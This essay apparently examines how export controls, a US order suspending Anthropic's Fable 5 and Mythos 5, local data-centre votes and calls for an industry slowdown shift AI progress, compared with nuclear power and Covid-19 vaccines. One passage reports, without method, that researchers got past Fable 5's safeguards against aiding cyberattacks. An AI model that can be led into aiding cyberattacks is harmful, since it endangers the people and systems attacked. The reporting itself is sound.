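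The rule affects supply, and the best available estimate of its effect is for Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models. Moonshot released major versions in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. An unnamed person with knowledge of the company told Reuters that Moonshot expects the usual six months between releases to become 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports the same person's estimate that the next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to the middle of 2027. On the old schedule, it would have come out in January 2027.

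That estimate assumes the worst case. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and that officials will judge each request separately. Moonshot has also been looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Doubling the gap between releases would not necessarily halve the pace of progress, because a model that takes twice as long may also be a bigger improvement.

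A second cause, the loss of distillation, is already slowing Chinese companies. They have used this technique to train models partly on the answers of stronger American ones, but Anthropic and OpenAI have become better at blocking it. Z.AI's GLM-5.5 missed its planned November release partly for this reason, according to one of the Reuters sources. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the loss of distillation affects the later stages of training, and therefore near-term updates, while the chip rule affects the large training runs behind flagship models. It will be hard to tell how much each cause contributes to any delay in the next Kimi model.

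Earlier chip controls give reason for caution. Kimi K3 matched leading American models in July 2026, after nearly four years of restrictions. Two days later, its developer, Moonshot, stopped taking new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity (Liu, *What is China's Kimi K3*, 2026). Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* describes the same problem with Kimi K2 a year earlier. The controls seem to have limited the use of Chinese models more than their development, partly because companies could train on rented chips abroad. The new rule is the first to restrict those rentals directly.

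In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, Tom's Hardware reports a September estimate that models with downloadable weights, many of them Chinese, were three to six months behind the leaders, and that the gap could grow to nine months. This suggests the restrictions could delay Chinese companies by another three to six months, but they would delay only those companies, so they need not change when anyone in the world first reaches a given level of AI capability. Chan expects the gap to widen at first, but thinks the restrictions could eventually make China's industry less dependent on foreign supply.

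### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality as they used the models, so it switched both off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

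The order followed reports that researchers at Amazon had got past the safeguards meant to stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that other public models could do what the researchers had shown. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* quotes an unnamed White House official who called the order a last resort after hours of "begging them" to cooperate. Mythos 5 returned on 26 June, but only for approved American organisations. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

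The order's effect on use is unusually clear because the models became unavailable from one day to the next and nothing else about them changed. Customers lost 19 days of access to Fable 5. Any effect on invention was probably small. Even if the order had stopped all of Anthropic's research for those 19 days, the time horizons of Anthropic's models would have ended up only about 11 percent shorter than otherwise, assuming METR's latest doubling time of about 110 days. That difference is far too small for METR to detect.

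The episode may have affected later releases more. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI, at the government's request, first gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of vetted partners. De Mooy writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that this restricted release lasted two weeks. A June executive order also called for a framework under which developers would show the government new models up to 30 days before release. These delays do not accumulate if companies keep working on the next model during each review. The public sees progress a few weeks late, and forecasters who use release dates should allow for that.

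### Local votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, communities in ten American states voted on 41 measures concerning data centres. At least 33 of them voted to keep data centres out, including at least six that banned construction, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). One measure in Kansas bans for ten years any facility that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it. The industry won only in Harwood, a small town in North Dakota. Other measures limited the size of data centres or required public hearings before approval, according to Javaid's *From data centers to abortion* (2026).

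The votes were local, and a developer that one town rejects can apply in another, so the votes limit where companies build more than how much they build. But moving takes time, especially if the developer has to join a new queue for a grid connection. Opposition is also widespread. In an August survey, 75 percent of Americans opposed data centres in their own communities, and more than 1,000 communities acted to restrict AI infrastructure during 2026.

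RegLayer, a company that tracks regulation, counted at least 47 large data centre projects that developers delayed or withdrew, or that authorities blocked, in 2026. It calls this count conservative. The count doesn't measure lost compute, because many planned data centres would never have opened anyway. The research firm Bernstein considers only about 35 percent of the planned American capacity credible. The industry may lose very little compute if most of the 47 are weak projects, but it loses much more if most are sites that already have power and tenants. Researchers would have to follow individual developers to find out how many built elsewhere, and how much later.

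### Amodei's call to slow down

AI companies could also choose to slow down. In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Amodei urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up. ETV Bharat reports that he named AI's growing ability to build its own successors as the main cause of recent advances and proposed that outside evaluators work inside the leading companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported giving evaluators the same access as employees.

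Competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree on anything further. Six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption to hold safety talks. A company may still slow down alone, but it risks losing customers and staff to competitors that do not.

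By December, companies had changed how they report on progress more than how fast they pursue it. Anthropic had committed to accepting evaluators. Zvi reported on 26 November that OpenAI had published figures on how its first stage of training had improved over time and had suggested that the industry use them to measure its pace. Both companies kept releasing stronger models throughout the autumn, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

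METR's study of Anthropic found progress at about twice its earlier rate, but its data ended in late October, less than seven weeks after the essay. If Anthropic had cut its pace by a tenth on the day the essay came out, it would have lost about five days of progress by then, too little for anyone outside the company to notice. The lack of a visible slowdown therefore rules out an abrupt halt but is only weak evidence against a modest slowdown.

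### Nuclear power and Covid-19 vaccines

Older technologies have longer records. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission expected about 1,000 nuclear reactors to be operating in the country by 2000, but the actual number was just over 100. Every reactor that American utilities ordered between 1974 and 1978 was later cancelled, and they ordered no more for about 30 years after that.

Public opposition was only one of the reasons American utilities stopped ordering nuclear reactors. The best-known American nuclear accident, at Three Mile Island, happened in March 1979, after orders had stopped. After the 1973 oil crisis, growth in electricity demand fell from about 7 percent a year to less than half that, so utilities needed fewer plants of any kind. Interest rates also rose, and safety rules changed during construction, so builders had to redo finished work.

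France had access to the same technology as the United States but came to rely on nuclear power far more. Its government decided in 1974 to build reactors quickly, and nuclear power's share of French electricity rose from about 8 percent in 1973 to about 75 percent in 1990. The US share reached about 20 percent. The comparison is imperfect because France had little coal, oil or gas of its own and a single state-owned utility that could order many similar reactors. Even so, the difference is too large and lasted too long to be explained by the technology. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus found a similar contrast in construction costs in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016). Costs rose steeply in the United States but much less in many other countries, and fell in some of them for a time.

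These decisions affected the use of a technology that engineers had already invented. They may also have slowed its improvement, since an industry that stops building can no longer learn from new projects.

Covid-19 vaccines are the opposite case. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020. Moderna injected its first volunteer on 16 March, and on 11 December the United States authorised a vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech, 11 months after the genome came out. The previous fastest vaccine, for mumps in the 1960s, took about four years.

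Governments shortened the wait for COVID-19 vaccines mainly by taking on financial risk. A drug company normally finishes one stage of testing before it pays for the next, and builds a production line only when it expects approval. The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, committed about $18 billion in 2020, much of it for doses that companies would make before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Companies also overlapped the stages of their trials, but the safety and effectiveness trials still had tens of thousands of participants.

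Public money's contribution to the three years saved is less certain. Pfizer turned down American development funding and still finished a week before Moderna, which had taken it. But Pfizer had a government order worth $1.95 billion if its vaccine succeeded, and its partner BioNTech had support from Germany. Common infections also shortened Pfizer's trial, which recorded the 170 cases it needed within four months.

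Earlier research mattered at least as much as the money in developing Covid-19 vaccines. Scientists had worked on mRNA for decades and had learned from related coronaviruses which protein to target. HIV researchers had no such preparation. In 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Forty years and billions of dollars later, there was still no licensed vaccine. Money could remove the waiting between known steps, as it did for Covid-19, but it could not guarantee a missing discovery by a given date.

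### Simultaneous invention and competition

Policy shifted the timing by years in both the nuclear and vaccine cases. Some writers accept this but think it makes little difference to the eventual outcome. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who founded the work-automation start-up Mechanize, argue in *The future of AI is already written* (2025) that nature and earlier inventions largely determine the order in which people discover technologies. They compare civilisation to a stream running down a valley. On their view, AI will eventually automate all work, and a society can choose only whether to hasten this or leave it to others.

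Their evidence includes simultaneous inventions. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on 14 February 1876. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases. If several people are close to the same invention, stopping one of them delays the invention very little.

This is good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable, but weaker evidence about laws, taxes or shortages, which affect all the inventors in a country at once. A worldwide shortage of memory chips would slow every AI company, even if many of them were close to the same result.

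The founders also argue that a country that gives up a powerful technology falls behind those that adopt it, so it must eventually adopt the technology or lose influence. The gap between American and Chinese models gives a rough estimate of how much one country could delay AI on its own. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that American government evaluators judged one leading Chinese model about eight months behind in May 2026, and in July found another comparable to an American model from about six months earlier. If every American company stopped and Chinese companies kept their pace, the world would reach each later milestone only six to eight months late.

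The real delay would probably be longer, because Chinese companies depend partly on American chips and on training their models with answers from American ones. If the American companies stopped, the Chinese companies would soon have no better models to learn from. Competition can also slow technology down. The United States adopted the chip rule to delay Chinese models because it sees China as a rival.

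Katja Grace, who led the surveys of AI researchers, collected counterexamples in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Societies have held back human cloning, the genetic modification of people, and many uses of nuclear power, although each offered benefits to somebody. American regulators also barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace argues that people often decline valuable technologies through ordinary caution, regulation and public distaste, without a world government or a treaty.

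A determinist can answer that these technologies were easier to refuse. A country without strep A vaccines does not lose a war or an export industry as a result, and a utility that rejects nuclear power can burn coal or gas. A general technology for replacing labour has no obvious substitute. But a 30-year delay would matter to nearly everyone alive when it begins, even if the technology eventually arrives.

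In *On Technological Determinism*, Allan Dafoe (2015) explains how both sides can be right. Over long periods and across many societies, technology can seem to follow its own path, because military and economic competition removes the groups that choose badly. Over a few years, or within one organisation, people's choices can matter a great deal. People have more freedom to choose, and keep it for longer, where competition is weak.

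Most AI forecasts that give a date look only a few years ahead. By Dafoe's reasoning, a law, a credit squeeze or a company's decision has the most influence relative to competition over that range. The argument for determinism therefore supports confidence about the direction of AI much more than about whether a milestone comes in 2027 or 2031.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Forecasts can influence these choices. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy, a prediction that comes true because people act on it, and its opposite, a prediction that fails for the same reason.

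Moore's law became partly self-fulfilling because companies planned around it. From the 1990s until 2016, the chip industry published roadmaps that turned the expected rate of improvement into targets for each kind of equipment and material. Companies that made lenses or chemicals could then prepare for chips that did not yet exist, and no manufacturer wanted to fall behind schedule. Some of the regularity that makes Moore's law a favourite example of trend extrapolation therefore came from this planning. Nobody knows how much, because there is no chip industry without roadmaps to compare it with.

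AI companies could agree to treat a published trend as a limit on how fast their models improve. OpenAI has proposed measuring improvement by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Extrapolating the trend would work well while the agreement lasted. It would fail as soon as a company left, and past measurements would not predict when that would happen.

A financial forecast can make one of its predictions more likely to come true and another less likely. Mint's *AI spending vs returns* reports an estimate by the consultancy Gartner that data-centre owners need $8.5 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030 but will receive no more than $3.6 trillion. If lenders believe this, they will charge higher interest, and weak companies will fail sooner, as Gartner expects. But fewer data centres would then share the revenue, so the survivors' shortfall could be smaller than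 forecast.

Warnings about AI are the forecasts most likely to prove wrong because people act on them. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that governments do not intervene, yet the group publishes them partly to persuade governments to act. Suppose officials read a forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and limit training runs, and the milestone arrives in 2030. The forecast would be three years off, but it may have been right about what would have happened without the limits. The same forecast could also frighten a rival government into spending more, which would bring the date forward.
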